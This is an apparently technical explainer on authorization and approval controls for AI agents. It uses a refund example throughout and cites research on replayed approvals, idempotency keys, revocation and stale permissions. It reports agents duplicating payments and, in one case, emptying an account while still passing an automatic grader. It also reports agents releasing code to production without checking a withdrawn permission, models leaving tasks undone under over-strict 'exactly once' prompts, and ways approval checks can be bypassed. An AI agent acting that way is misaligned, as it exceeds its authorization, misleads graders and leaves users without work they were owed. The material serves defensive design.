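Each SUDP approval also states how many times the custodian may carry out the operation. The user can set this number to 1 for a single-use approval, or choose a higher number or no limit, for example to let an agent read an inbox. The value r only stops someone from submitting the same signature again, so the custodian must also count the uses. In a benchmark on one machine with a simulated signing device, a call through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. These times exclude how long a person needs to decide. Yu and colleagues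 support the design with written proofs and report no attack tests.

| Design | What the approval covers | Approver's own signature | Single use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas lecture | Exact action | No | Yes, if marking the nonce is atomic |
| ADR 0030 | Exact action | No | Yes, in tests |
| OpenClaw's design | Exact command for "allow once" | No | Yes for "allow once", no for "allow always" |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Exact call, or a tool for the whole run | No | No, restoring an old copy repeats the call |
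| SUDP | Exact operation | Yes | Yes, if the user sets the limit to 1 |
| ASU | Exact action | Yes | Yes, unless the user also allows similar actions |

For the shop, the signature matters less than the record of used approvals. A shared key, or an unsigned record in a database that Worker A can't write to, would be enough to stop a second $500 payment from the same approval. Neither would stop the approval service from issuing two approvals for one click. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) prevents this by making every retry reuse the identifier of the original decision.

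## One approval, several executions

Suppose the approval service keeps the staff member's decision on file and issues a signed approval whenever a worker asks for one. The customer can then receive the refund on order 1182 twice:

| Event | Approvals used | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Worker A uses the first approval, and the payment service sends the money | 1 | $500 |
| The network loses the payment service's reply | 1 | $500 |
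| Worker A asks again, and the approval service issues a second approval with a fresh nonce | 1 | $500 |
| Worker A uses the second approval | 2 | $1,000 |

Both approvals pass every check in `redeem`, and the gateway accepts each nonce only once, but the staff member clicked "approve" just once. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, by Jinghan Xu and colleagues, calls this semantic replay, which means the agent reuses the authorization without reusing the token.

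A personal passkey makes the failure less likely, because the staff member has to sign the second approval too. But they may still sign it if the second request looks like a reminder of the first.

### How often agents ask again

Xu and colleagues gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and changes to credentials. They tested each action with four uncertain outcomes and ran each combination of model family, action and outcome three times, for 10,152 runs. The agent proposed an equivalent call again in 4,036 runs (39.8%).

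| What happened to the first call | Runs with an equivalent second call |
|---|---|
| Its acknowledgment got lost | 58% |
| It timed out | 46% |
| It returned an ambiguous result | 31% |
| The agent delegated the work or restarted | 24% |

The overall rate of repeated requests was between 36% and 44% for every model family. This rate does not measure repeated payments, and a second request is the right response if the first one failed. It shows how often a control has to distinguish a needed retry from a duplicate.

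The best models duplicate far fewer writes when they can check whether the first attempt succeeded. In Li's tests, six frontier models told to do everything exactly once duplicated only 0.5% of the writes whose reply was lost, because they usually checked before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated 18%. But the frontier models duplicated 56% of the writes that were still in transit when the agent checked. When the network delivered one request twice, the rate was 74%, although the agent had done nothing wrong.

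The same model can also behave differently from one run to the next. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes two runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment went through but returned an error. In one run the agent looked up its payments, found the $200 and went on to the next coworker. In the other it paid the first coworker again, which emptied the account, so it charged the last payment to the user's card. Both runs passed all eleven requirements of the task's automatic grader.

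Instructions against duplicating an action can lead a model to leave it undone. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026) tested two OpenAI models on tasks that called for exactly one invoice, ticket or charge. When the first attempt had never taken effect, the models completed only 39 of 576 tasks and left the rest undone. They completed all 576 when given a recovery procedure and a sentence explaining that "exactly one" referred to the final effect, not the number of attempts. In a separate test, the explanation alone was enough in 276 of 288 cases. A prompt that warns Worker A against double refunds may therefore leave some customers without any refund.

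### Which controls stop the second payment

Xu and colleagues compared controls on 282 scripted workflows. Each workflow included an unauthorized action, a change to an approved action, a new approval for a decision the agent had already used, and a second use of the same approval. The table shows how often each got through.

| Control | Unauthorized action | Changed action | New approval, same decision | Same approval twice |
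|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Authority check only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Progent | 11% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Record of use only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Authority check with CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Progent, PACT and AIRGuard decide whether an agent may take an action, but they don't count how many times the agent has taken it. A rule that permits a $500 refund will therefore permit the same refund again. Their 100% figures reflect what they were built to do, not poor engineering. A record of use counts executions but doesn't check whether the first one should have been allowed.

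SUDP's result depends on how the test handles confirmation. In the design by Yu and colleagues, the user's device signs every grant, so a second grant needs a second signature. The test instead allowed a new grant under the original confirmation, so the result applies to a system that asks the user once and then issues grants on its own.

### One record for each decision

CapLease, the remedy that Xu and colleagues propose, keeps one lasting record for each combination of an action and a human confirmation. The record also holds a budget, which is the number of times the action may run. For a refund the budget is 1, and the record goes through three steps:

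```
issue(refund, decision)
    if there is no record for this refund and decision:
        create one with status "issued"
    return the record

prepare(record)
    if record.status = "issued":
        record.status = "prepared"
        record.key    = digest(record number, slot, tool)
    otherwise refuse

commit(record, receipt)
    if record.status = "prepared" and receipt.key = record.key:
        record.status = "committed"
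```

The slot is the execution's number within the budget, so a refund has only slot 1. The first two steps must be atomic, like the nonce update in the previous section.

When Worker A retries after the lost reply, `issue` returns the existing record, which is already "prepared". The gateway can't prepare it again and can only resend the same refund with the same idempotency key. The payment service matches the key to the original request and returns the original result. The customer has received $500, and the gateway now has the receipt it needs to mark the record as committed.

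If Worker B takes over, it gets the same record, because a new worker or session doesn't create a new authorization. If Worker A delegates the refund to another agent, that agent draws on the same budget. A staff member can withdraw the approval only while the record is still "issued". A later decision to refund another $500 on the same order creates a new record.

Xu and colleagues summarize the protection as a chain of limits:

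effects ≤ admissions ≤ issues ≤ budget

An issue is an execution the system has made available, an admission is an execution it has let a worker start, and an effect is a change that happened in the target service. The limit on each depends on its own mechanism and assumptions.

| Limit | Mechanism | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Issues ≤ budget | One record per action and decision | The system recognizes equivalent requests, and each decision keeps one identifier |
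| Admissions ≤ issues | Each slot can go from "issued" to "prepared" only once | All workers use the same record, and nobody can restore an earlier version of it |
| Effects ≤ admissions | Every retry carries the same key | The target service applies each key only once |

The proof also assumes that nobody can forge a worker's identity or an authorization. In practice, the assumption about earlier versions is easy to break. If the shop restores yesterday's database backup, a refund paid this morning may be marked "issued" again.

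CapLease gives the worker a signed document that describes the authorization. Xu and colleagues tested whether the document mattered by building Server Ledger, which keeps the same records on the server and gives the worker only a reference to them. Neither design failed in any of the tests, which included eight workers competing for one approval and 28,200 races between a withdrawal and an execution. The protection therefore comes from the lasting record, and the shop can get it by adding one table to the gateway's database. The signed document could be useful where separate systems approve and execute an action and need to inspect its terms.

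In 12,000 further tests, the researchers killed and restarted the program at twelve different points. No used approval became available again, no extra execution started and, with a target that honored keys, no effect happened twice. Every operation that had reached "prepared" was recoverable, so the system didn't prevent these failures by refusing to continue. The records were in SQLite, a database that runs inside a single program, so the tests are weak evidence of how a ledger spread over several machines would behave.

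Recognizing equivalent requests is harder than counting them. A basic comparison treated 13.9% of 324 pairs of calls that would have had the same effect as different, and rules written for each tool reduced this to 0.9%. The tool-specific rules didn't treat any of 324 pairs with different effects as equivalent. A missed match is dangerous because the repeat looks like a new refund, and a staff member may approve it as one. The shop can avoid most of the guesswork by tying the record to the refund task instead of the agent's wording.

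An agent also needs to know why the system refused its request. On 100 tasks under attack, agents safely finished 9 after a plain refusal, 37 after a refusal with a structured reason, and 55 when the system also used that reason to guide a new plan.

### What the payment service has to do

The last limit in the chain depends on a company that the shop doesn't control. Xu and colleagues included a control test with a target that ignored idempotency keys. When the program crashed after the effect but before the receipt arrived, recovery repeated the effect. The record still limited the system to one admitted execution, but the target applied it twice.

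A better recovery program cannot fix this. Andreakis's proof covers a worker that reads only the shop's own records, and Li proves a similar result for one that can also query the payment service. Suppose the worker is guaranteed to complete the refund within an hour even if the first request is lost. It must then send a second request by that deadline if the first is lost. A late request looks the same to the worker as a lost one, so it sends a second request in that case too. If the first request arrives after that, the customer receives both refunds, a total of $1,000.

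Waiting solves the problem only if somebody knows the longest possible delay. When every late request took 90 seconds, a program that waited 120 seconds before checking raised the share of episodes with exactly one effect from 39% to 99%. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, a one-hour wait achieved only 84%, and the average episode took 50 minutes. Automatically attached idempotency keys achieved 94% in a minute and a half.

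When Li changed only the simulated services, so that every write accepted a key, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that misused the keys. After late requests, none of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate. But 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key caused one, as did both retries with a new key the agent had made up, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

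A misleading label can also make a model choose the wrong key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna the valid key and a useless one. Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the useless one an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models used the valid key every time. The gateway can remove this risk for all models by creating the key itself and replacing any key the agent supplies.

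The key must also stay the same when a different worker retries the action. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) compute the key from the agent's identifier, the action, its contents and a time interval. This works when the same agent retries within the same interval. If Worker B retries Worker A's refund, or the retry falls in the next interval, the key changes and the payment service treats the retry as a new request. CapLease avoids both problems because it derives the key from the record.

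The payment service has to reserve a request's key as soon as it accepts the request. Retinraj modeled a service that only checks whether an earlier request with the same key has finished. The original request passes the check and waits in a queue. The retry arrives, passes the same check and triggers a payment. The original then triggers a second payment, because nothing checks it again.

Services also delete old keys. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* says that the main version of the payment company's interface keeps keys for at least 24 hours and may then delete them. A retry after that can execute as a new request, so a refund that fails on Friday evening is no longer safe to resend on Monday morning. Stripe tells developers to retry only within the first 24 hours, with the same key and the same details. After that, it tells them not to retry with either the old key or a new one until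 they know what happened to the original request.

Many services don't offer keys. Li's simulated services accept them on only two of eleven kinds of write that would otherwise cause duplicates, which Li considers generous compared with many real services. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a standard header for sending keys over the web and list Stripe, Adyen and others as already using it. They warn that a client can't assume a server will respect the header. The proposal is still a draft, most recently revised by Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026) under the same title.

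### When nobody knows whether the refund happened

A key can prevent a second refund, but the shop may still not know whether the first one went through. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Song Xu (2026) tested this by crashing a program just after an action had taken effect. When the program used keys and a lasting record but didn't query the target after the crash, there were no duplicates, but all 100 outcomes remained unknown. When it also queried the target, it resolved all 100. In a related test without the record, recovery succeeded in 200 of 300 cases, compared with 300 of 300 for the full system.

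The full system handled about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest version. Song Xu's thousands of trials reused 24 cases on a target the same researcher had built, so they are better evidence of what each part does than of how often it would help in practice.

Until the shop has an answer, it should treat the refund as spent, as Zhu and Wang's budget rule does with an unconfirmed payment. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) adopts the same rule for its gateway. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) notes that holding a reservation indefinitely delays work but doesn't make it unsafe.

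The gateway should then query the payment service to find out what happened. Mansoor and colleagues let such a query return true, false or unknown, because a service may not yet show a recent change. An empty result is easy to misread as "false". Among Li's agents that checked a list after a lost reply and then retried, 13.4% caused a duplicate when the list could be out of date, compared with 0.8% when it was always current. Across all the faults in which the first request took effect, agents with no list duplicated 13% of writes, compared with 28% to 31% for agents with either kind of list, mostly because those without a list asked a person instead.

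Liu and colleagues accept a retry in only two situations. Either the original key is still valid for the same request, or there is proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and can't take effect later. Applied to the refund, their rule leads to these steps:

| What the payment service reports | Original key still valid | No valid key |
|---|---|---|
| Refund found | Mark as done | Mark as done |
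| First attempt ended without a refund | Resend with the same key | Send again under the same record |
| Not found, but may still arrive | Resend with the same key | Wait for the known maximum delay, then ask again |
| No clear answer | Resend with the same key | Hold the refund and ask a person |

Resending with the same key doesn't break the earlier rule that Worker B should send no new refund, because the payment service treats the copy as the old request. But resending doesn't always show whether the refund happened. If a Stripe request ends in a general server error, the refund may still have gone through, and the same key will keep returning the same error. Stripe recommends looking up the payment, checking the Stripe dashboard and reading the notifications it sends about completed operations. If the shop included its own refund number in the original request, it can match those notifications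 to order 1182. If the outcome is still unclear, a person should contact Stripe before anyone sends the refund again.

Before connecting an agent, a shop can find out how much of this is possible. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, list what a recovery program needs to know about a service, including how long the service keeps keys, how far its queries lag, the longest an accepted request can take, and whether a reply confirms the result or only that the request arrived. Where a service offers no reliable way to tell a pending effect from a finished one, they accept that a task may stay unresolved.

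They also tested whether a planning program should suggest the next step. Two models tried to recover from failures under the same safety checks, with and without the program's advice. The models reached a provably safe completion in 30 of 58 cases with the advice and in 9 without it. The planner knew every way the simulated services could behave, which a real shop would not.

### Which calls an agent may repeat

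A worker recovering from a crash has to deal with many calls besides the refund. Dai recommends an effect log, which records every call and its response, as the gateway does for refunds. After a crash, the system uses the log and the type of each call to decide which calls to repeat.

| Type of call | Example in the shop | After a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Pure read | Look up order 1182 | Repeat it |
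| Idempotent write | Pay a refund with an idempotency key | Repeat it with the same key |
| Irreversible write | Email the customer | Return the recorded result |
| Read followed by a write | Refund half of the remaining charge | Use the recorded reading |

Dai considers the last type the most dangerous. If the customer paid $1,000, a refund of half the remaining charge is $500. A worker that restarts after the refund reads a remaining charge of $500 and proposes $250. Because the amount differs, neither the digest nor the payment service will detect the repeat. The log prevents this by giving the worker the original reading. If the program crashes after sending an email but before recording the result, the shop must resolve another unknown outcome.

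Some writes are safe to repeat because the target checks a condition first. In Song Xu's tests, the systems without protection duplicated every alert and every ticket update when replies were lost or delayed. They never duplicated a change to a case's status, because the target accepted the change only if the case still had the expected earlier status.

All of this depends on correct labels. Xu and colleagues ran 9,584 security cases, introducing one kind of error at a time. With correct information, no unsafe action went through. When they marked tools with side effects as read-only, 9,302 cases (97%) ended in an unsafe action, because the system didn't require authorization for calls it treated as harmless. Treating outside content as if it came from the user led to 9,020 unsafe cases, and leaving out the organization's policy led to 141.

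A signature on the label protects it from tampering. In a test with 27 high-risk tools, the system accepted every altered label when the labels were unsigned and rejected every one when they were signed. But a signature can't correct a mistake by the person who wrote the label.

In MCP, the server that provides a tool can label it as read-only or safe to repeat. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, these labels are only hints, and a program must not trust them unless it trusts the server. If a label is missing, the default is to assume that the tool changes things, may destroy data and isn't safe to repeat. The shop can apply the same default to any tool its staff haven't classified. Before staff label a tool as safe to repeat, they can call it twice on a test account and compare the target's records.

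## Approvals that no longer match the action or the facts

Suppose the staff member approves the $500 refund on order 1182 at 14:05, and at 14:10 the customer's bank reverses the original card payment, returning the $500. At 14:12 a worker presents the approval. Every check in `redeem` passes because the digest matches, the approval has eight minutes left, and nobody has used its nonce. The gateway sends the refund, and the customer ends up with $1,000.

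The gateway did exactly what the staff member approved, but the reason for approving it no longer applied. Withdrawing the approval at 14:10 wouldn't have helped, because `redeem` doesn't check whether an approval is still in force. Comparing digests prevents a different failure, paying order 1183 on an approval for order 1182. It can't detect a changed fact or a withdrawn approval, because neither changes the request.

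### Seventeen flaws in released products

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 advisories. Twelve concern mismatches of this kind, and five concern approvals that stayed in effect after a script, file link, setting or policy changed.

Some of the 12 flaws occurred because the approval screen left out part of a command. Others came from applying a saved decision too broadly. For example, a person who permanently allowed one exact command also unknowingly allowed the same program to run with different arguments.

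OSV's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes one of the 12. OpenClaw can run commands on several machines, but its approvals didn't name the machine, so an approval meant for one also worked on another. The fix stores the machine's identifier with the approval and rejects the approval on any other machine.

GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes one of the five, also in OpenClaw. An approval to run a script recorded the command but not the script's contents, so the approval still worked after the script had changed. A first fix on March 7, 2026 compared the script with a copy taken at approval, but only for some kinds of script. A review the next day found two kinds it had missed, and the complete fix followed on March 9.

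Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and the rest concern Cursor and Claude Code. Santos-Grueiro counted only flaws that the vendor had fixed, and excluded forged approvals and actions that ran without any approval. The split between 12 and five is therefore weak evidence of which failure is more common elsewhere.

Ordinary software has had the same problem. Jenkins (2024) disclosed that its automated build-and-test server let users rebuild an earlier run after an administrator had revoked approval of the run's script, because the server didn't check the approval again before the rebuild. According to a copy of the notice at Openwall (2024), the flaw didn't affect scripts that had never been approved.

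### The gap between check and use

Security engineers call it a time-of-check to time-of-use gap when a program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts on the old result. Vendors gave this label to four of the five advisories about outdated approvals and to none of the 12 mismatches.

An agent may spend minutes between reading a record and acting on it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built 66 tasks to study this delay. They rewrote the prompt, watched for changes in the data, and merged separate tools into one, but together these defenses reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%.

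Web pages can also change between an agent's plan and its click. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found this weakness to be widespread among ten open-source browser agents. Its fix is to check the page immediately before the agent acts. This makes the gap much shorter, but the page can still change after the last check.

Another agent's permitted work can make an approval out of date. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 budget credits when two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit from different accounts. Both requests are checked against a total of 9, so both are allowed and the team spends 11. When Peng and Wu ran 256 competing transfers on a budget with room for 50, a policy program that received the current total with each request allowed about 81. Versions that handled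 the check and the transfer as a single step allowed exactly 50.

The lecture slides from UT Austin therefore put the facts into the proposal. The makeup quiz proposal states that the quiz is unpublished and that no student has attempted it, and the program checks both facts again at the "last responsible moment." If either has changed, the program stops, reports what it found and prepares a new proposal for approval.

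### Five conditions at the moment of the change

Santos-Grueiro's commit-time authorization requires five conditions to hold when the target service makes a change permanent. For the refund, they might look like this:

| Condition | What must be true | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | The staff member's approval is still in force | Approval service |
| Current facts | Nobody has already reversed or refunded the $500 payment | Payment service |
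| Finished dependencies | The fraud check on the order is complete | Fraud-check program |
| Exact match | The order, amount and destination are the approved ones | Gateway |
| Eligible path | The worker's lease is current and nobody has canceled the task | Orchestrator |

A shop with no fraud check can leave out the dependency. It can also omit the current facts or the eligible path for actions where they don't matter, but every policy needs a live grant and an exact match.

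CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's implementation, gets signed statements about these conditions from the services responsible for them. The agent can name an approval but can't write or alter the statements. CommitGate looks for an approval that meets every condition and refuses the action if it finds none. The target service then has to check again in the same indivisible step as its write, because an approval can lapse after CommitGate answers. CommitGate's own check mainly serves to refuse invalid actions early and give a reason.

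*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) measured how much each part of such a check contributes. A program generated 10,302 cases in which an agent had permission to act, and in 4,403 of them a later change made the action invalid. A system that relied on its earlier check let all 4,403 through. Comparing only the action at the moment of the change let 60.5% through, and comparing only the permission and related facts let 39.0% through. Comparing both stopped every invalid action, and none of the methods refused a valid one.

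These results depend on whether the check covers the kinds of change that occur. Shu's full method let through 25% of 2,560 attacks from an outside test suite, because the suite also altered facts that the method didn't record. Zheng and Yang, who run a security company, wrote that suite to test their own control, which stopped every attack (*CONTINUITY*, 2026). Shu also reports a 44.5% failure rate for a reimplementation of another design, labeled "CommitGuard-faithful." Santos-Grueiro responds that the reimplementation used a different policy and target service from CommitGate, so the figure is weak evidence about CommitGate.

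### Two approvals that each supply half

Checking all five conditions one by one is still not enough when a change has more than one approval. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent wants to change the status of a support ticket, which is now at version 8. There are two approvals on file:

| | Ticket version when given | Still in force |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | 7 | Yes |
| Approval 4 | 8 | No, its owner revoked it |

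A program can wrongly treat a change as authorized if it checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval covers the current version. Here, the first check finds approval 3 and the second finds approval 4. Both approvals are genuine, but approval 3 covers an earlier version of the ticket and approval 4 is no longer in force, so nobody has authorized the change to version 8.

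The program has applied the weaker of these two rules:

```
Weaker:    for every condition, some approval meets it
Required:  some approval meets every condition
```

The program can apply the required rule only if each signed statement includes the approval it belongs to. It can then refuse to combine the live grant from approval 3 with the version from approval 4. The rule can also let an action proceed after an approval is withdrawn. If two managers approve the same change and one withdraws, the remaining approval is enough, provided it meets every condition.

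Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this failure with LangChain, a library for building agents. An adapter that checked the approvals' names rejected the combination, but the same adapter applied the change when that check was removed. No advisory in the collection involves combined approvals. For a shop that keeps one approval per refund, the simpler risks matter more.

### Reservations between two services

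The shop can check its own approvals and record the refund as "sending" in one database transaction. This isn't possible if one service stores approvals and another stores the records the agent would change. The second service can check that an approval is in force, but the approval may no longer be in force by the time the service writes the change.

Santos-Grueiro tested this with an approval service and a ticket service, changing the approval while the ticket stayed the same. Checking the ticket's version never detected the changed approval. Rechecking the approval before the write stopped writes whose approval had already lapsed, but not those whose approval lapsed after the recheck. Only a method based on short-lived reservations stopped both, and it still allowed valid writes.

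A reservation is a permit for one exact change. The approval service checks that the approval is in force, then issues a reservation that specifies the change, the ticket version, an expiry time and a nonce. The ticket service accepts the reservation only if the change and ticket version match, the reservation hasn't expired and the nonce is unused. It marks the nonce as used in the same transaction as the write, and doesn't need to call the approval service again.

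However, the reservation stays valid even if someone withdraws the approval. Suppose a reservation lasts 60 seconds, the approval service's clock is half a second fast and the ticket service's clock is half a second slow. If the approval service issues the reservation at 14:00:00, its clock shows 14:00:00.5, so it sets the expiry to 14:01:00.5. The ticket service's clock doesn't reach that time until the actual time is 14:01:01. The reservation can therefore remain valid for up to 61 seconds after a withdrawal.

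In general, with a lifetime τ and clocks that may each be wrong by ε, the limit is

τ + 2ε.

A 60-second lifetime is generous if a program uses the reservation immediately. The approval service issues the reservation after a person decides, so the time spent deciding doesn't count towards the 60 seconds. On cloud machines with 16 simultaneous workers, at least 99.69% of changes to separate records finished within a 300-millisecond lifetime. When all 16 workers tried to change the same record, only one succeeded each time. Its write created a new version of the record, so the other 15 would have failed even with a longer lifetime.

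Santos-Grueiro tested withdrawals during a reservation only with simulated clock ticks. A reservation issued at tick 10 with an expiry at tick 12 still worked after a withdrawal at tick 11 and stopped working at tick 13. For withdrawals to take effect at once, either reservations have to be cancellable or the two services have to coordinate the write.

Zheng and Yang's design checks for withdrawal when the target service uses the permit, so it refuses in a case where a reservation would still work. But when Santos-Grueiro ran its code, it applied a permit for ticket version 7 to version 8. *AID-Guard* (2026), a design for agents that delegate work, covers both problems if the target service cooperates. It checks authority when it registers a request, when it issues a permit and when a worker claims the permit, and it requires the target service to enforce the approved version.

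### Releasing code after permission has gone

Santos-Grueiro used OpenHands, an open-source system for running coding agents, to test whether agents would release finished code after losing permission to do so. Each agent had to fix an old bug in the Python library Requests, test the fix and publish it. A release service outside the agent's workspace controlled two destinations, production (the live version) and staging, each with its own permission. The instructions named a command for checking permission and told the agent to use staging if it lost permission for production.

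GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each ran two such tasks twice under each of four conditions. The table combines their results, with 12 runs per condition.

| Production permission | Release service checks it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stays valid | Yes | 12 authorized production releases |
| Withdrawn without notice | Yes | 11 staging releases, 1 run without a release |
| Withdrawn visibly | Yes | 12 staging releases |
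| Withdrawn without notice | No | 12 unauthorized production releases |

The result in the last row was certain once the agents asked to publish, because that version never checked the permission. It did check that the code repository was in the expected state, and the code passed all its tests. A team that looked only at test results would have seen 12 successful releases.

No agent in the silent runs checked its permission before first trying to publish, although the instructions named the command for checking it. In the same paper's service tests, by contrast, GPT called the status tool in almost every run. After a refusal, the agents nearly always completed the permitted alternative. They had been explicitly told to use staging, so the test doesn't show that they would have found a safe alternative themselves.

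Two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 4 31B, published in only 2 of their 32 runs. Most of the other runs ended in errors or reached the step limit, including runs where permission never changed, so they are poor evidence of how these models respond to a refusal.

### Facts that move while a person decides

Rechecking protects the shop's money but can invalidate an approval that a person has already given. Peng and Wu tested transfers that waited one second for approval while competing transfers drew on the same budget. Rechecking after the decision invalidated every pending approval, because a competing transfer had used the budget first. Setting the amount aside during the wait preserved all the approvals. Locking the budget did too, but competing transfers then had to wait for the decision.

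If the shop has $700 left in its daily refund budget, it can set aside $500 while the staff member considers order 1182. A $200 refund on another order can still go ahead, but a $300 refund has to wait for a larger budget. If the staff member says no, the $500 becomes available again.

Peng and Wu used scripted requests rather than live models. Their prototype slowed down under heavy load. With 64 teams, 12.4% of unrelated transfers finished during the wait when the prototype set amounts aside, compared with 18.0% when it rechecked. It doesn't protect outside services that can't join a database transaction, which Peng and Wu leave to future work.

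The shop also has to decide which facts an approval should depend on. In Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, each approval depended on the version of the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read still caused refusals. In another case, each of the five models requested two changes in one message, and both were approved at version 7. The first change raised the ticket to version 8, which invalidated the approval for the second. Without the adapter, LangChain applied both changes.

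Refusing the second change is sensible only if that change depended on what the first one altered. Before issuing the refund, the shop should check whether the payment is still there to return, but a new phone number on the customer's account shouldn't block the refund. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that too many requests for fresh approval tire people out and lead them to grant broad, lasting permissions.

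### Withdrawing an approval

The shop can let staff withdraw an unused approval with another conditional write:

```
UPDATE approvals
SET    status = 'withdrawn'
WHERE  nonce = ?  AND  status = 'unused'
```

If this update changes one row, the approval is no longer "unused" and the gateway will refuse the refund. If it changes no row, the approval may already have been used, so the screen should tell the staff member that the refund may be on its way instead of reporting a successful withdrawal.

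Withdrawing permission can't stop a request that has already been sent. *Matoi* (2026) acknowledges this limit in a test with GitHub. The program checked permission just before sending each request, but GitHub made the change later, and the test didn't establish a maximum delay. *Matoi* concludes that if a target service can't check current permission itself, the system must either state how long a withdrawal may take or stop reusing the permission automatically.

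Work may also continue where the agent's program no longer controls it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that leaves a message in a queue before being shut down. The controller receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's access token and detects that the agent's process has ended. A remote worker can still pick up the message and make the change.

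The proposed solution first stops the system from issuing new permissions under the withdrawn authorization. Every target service then refuses that authorization, and the system accounts for messages in transit and changes that services had already accepted. If a service can't supply this information, the result is "indeterminate" rather than "finished," however long the system has waited. A worker that also has permission from someone else may continue only after explicitly switching to that permission.

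In scripted tests, a late change was still accepted in all three runs that only canceled the task or retired the authorization. The target service rejected the change in all four runs where it had started refusing the old authorization, including one after a restart. The shop should therefore check for scheduled retries and delegated tasks as well as the worker that first proposed the refund.

### What the proofs assume

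Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove three main results about commit-time authorization. The selection step returns only an approval that meets every condition. Every change the protected service records had such an approval when the service made it. A reservation works at most once, and only for the exact change it names.

These proofs apply to a mathematical model, and the shop could break the assumptions behind them in ordinary ways:

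| Assumption | How the shop could break it |
|---|---|
| Every change goes through the protected service | A worker pays refunds directly with the payment password |
| The check and the change are one indivisible step | The gateway checks the approval, and another company pays later |
| The policy lists every fact that matters | Nobody thought of reversed card payments |
| Services report facts honestly and never reuse an approval's identifier | The approval service records the wrong ticket version |
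| Clock errors stay within a known limit | One server's clock is five minutes slow |
| The record of used nonces never loses an entry | Someone restores yesterday's database |

The model also leaves out crash recovery and policy changes, and Lean did not check that the Python programs match the model. The proof that an accepted approval belongs to the current version depends on the services recording that version correctly. Santos-Grueiro's two prototypes with separate services didn't fully meet this condition. One, for example, used the ticket version the agent had seen, which the tests had set up to be the correct one.

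## Which actions need approval, and what reviewers catch

All of these checks protect a decision somebody has already made. If the staff member approves a fraudulent $500 refund without reading the request, the gateway still issues the refund, because the signature is valid and the facts are current. The quality of the decision depends on the reviewer, and partly on how many other requests they have seen that day.

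### Five tiers of actions

The course at UT Austin sorts actions by their consequences and by how easily someone can undo them.

| Tier | Examples from the course | Default control |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read code, inspect logs | Automatic, with limited credentials |
| Local and reversible | Edit a private working copy, run tests | Automatic, with a list of changes and a cleanup |
| Shared and reversible | Draft a code change for others to review | Notify people |
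| External and consequential | Send an email, publish a grade, deploy software | A person approves the exact action |
| Irreversible or destructive | Delete data, replace a root key | Two people approve, or someone uses an emergency procedure |

An action's tier depends on its impact, not on how hard it is to program, so a one-line email to a customer is in the fourth tier and a thousand-line edit to a private copy is in the second.

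A refund sends money through another company's system, so on a strict reading of the course, a person should approve even a $20 refund. The course sets no dollar thresholds for approval, but a shop probably should. At a wage of $30 an hour, a 30-second review costs 25 cents. Assuming reviewers catch every mistake, reviewing $20 refunds saves money if more than one in 80 is wrong. For $500 refunds, the threshold is one in 2,000. The shop might let its policy service sign $20 refunds within fixed limits, but require approval from one staff member for a $500 refund and from two for a $50,000 refund.

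The rule for choosing an approval tier has to count the total refunded per order, per customer and per day, as well as the amount of each refund, because 2,500 refunds of $20 cost as much as one of $50,000. Otherwise, an agent that can't get approval for a $500 refund could send 25 refunds of $20.

Staff should assign the tiers themselves if the list of operations is short. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 sort tools into categories such as spending and deleting, using only the tools' descriptions. In simulated bans on each category, the model's sorting let through 14% of the tools that should have been blocked. When the model sorted ten difficult tools again, it gave five of them different action labels.

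### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August. These rates don't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they don't agree to everything, but people can reject a plan because they want something different, not because they think it's unsafe.

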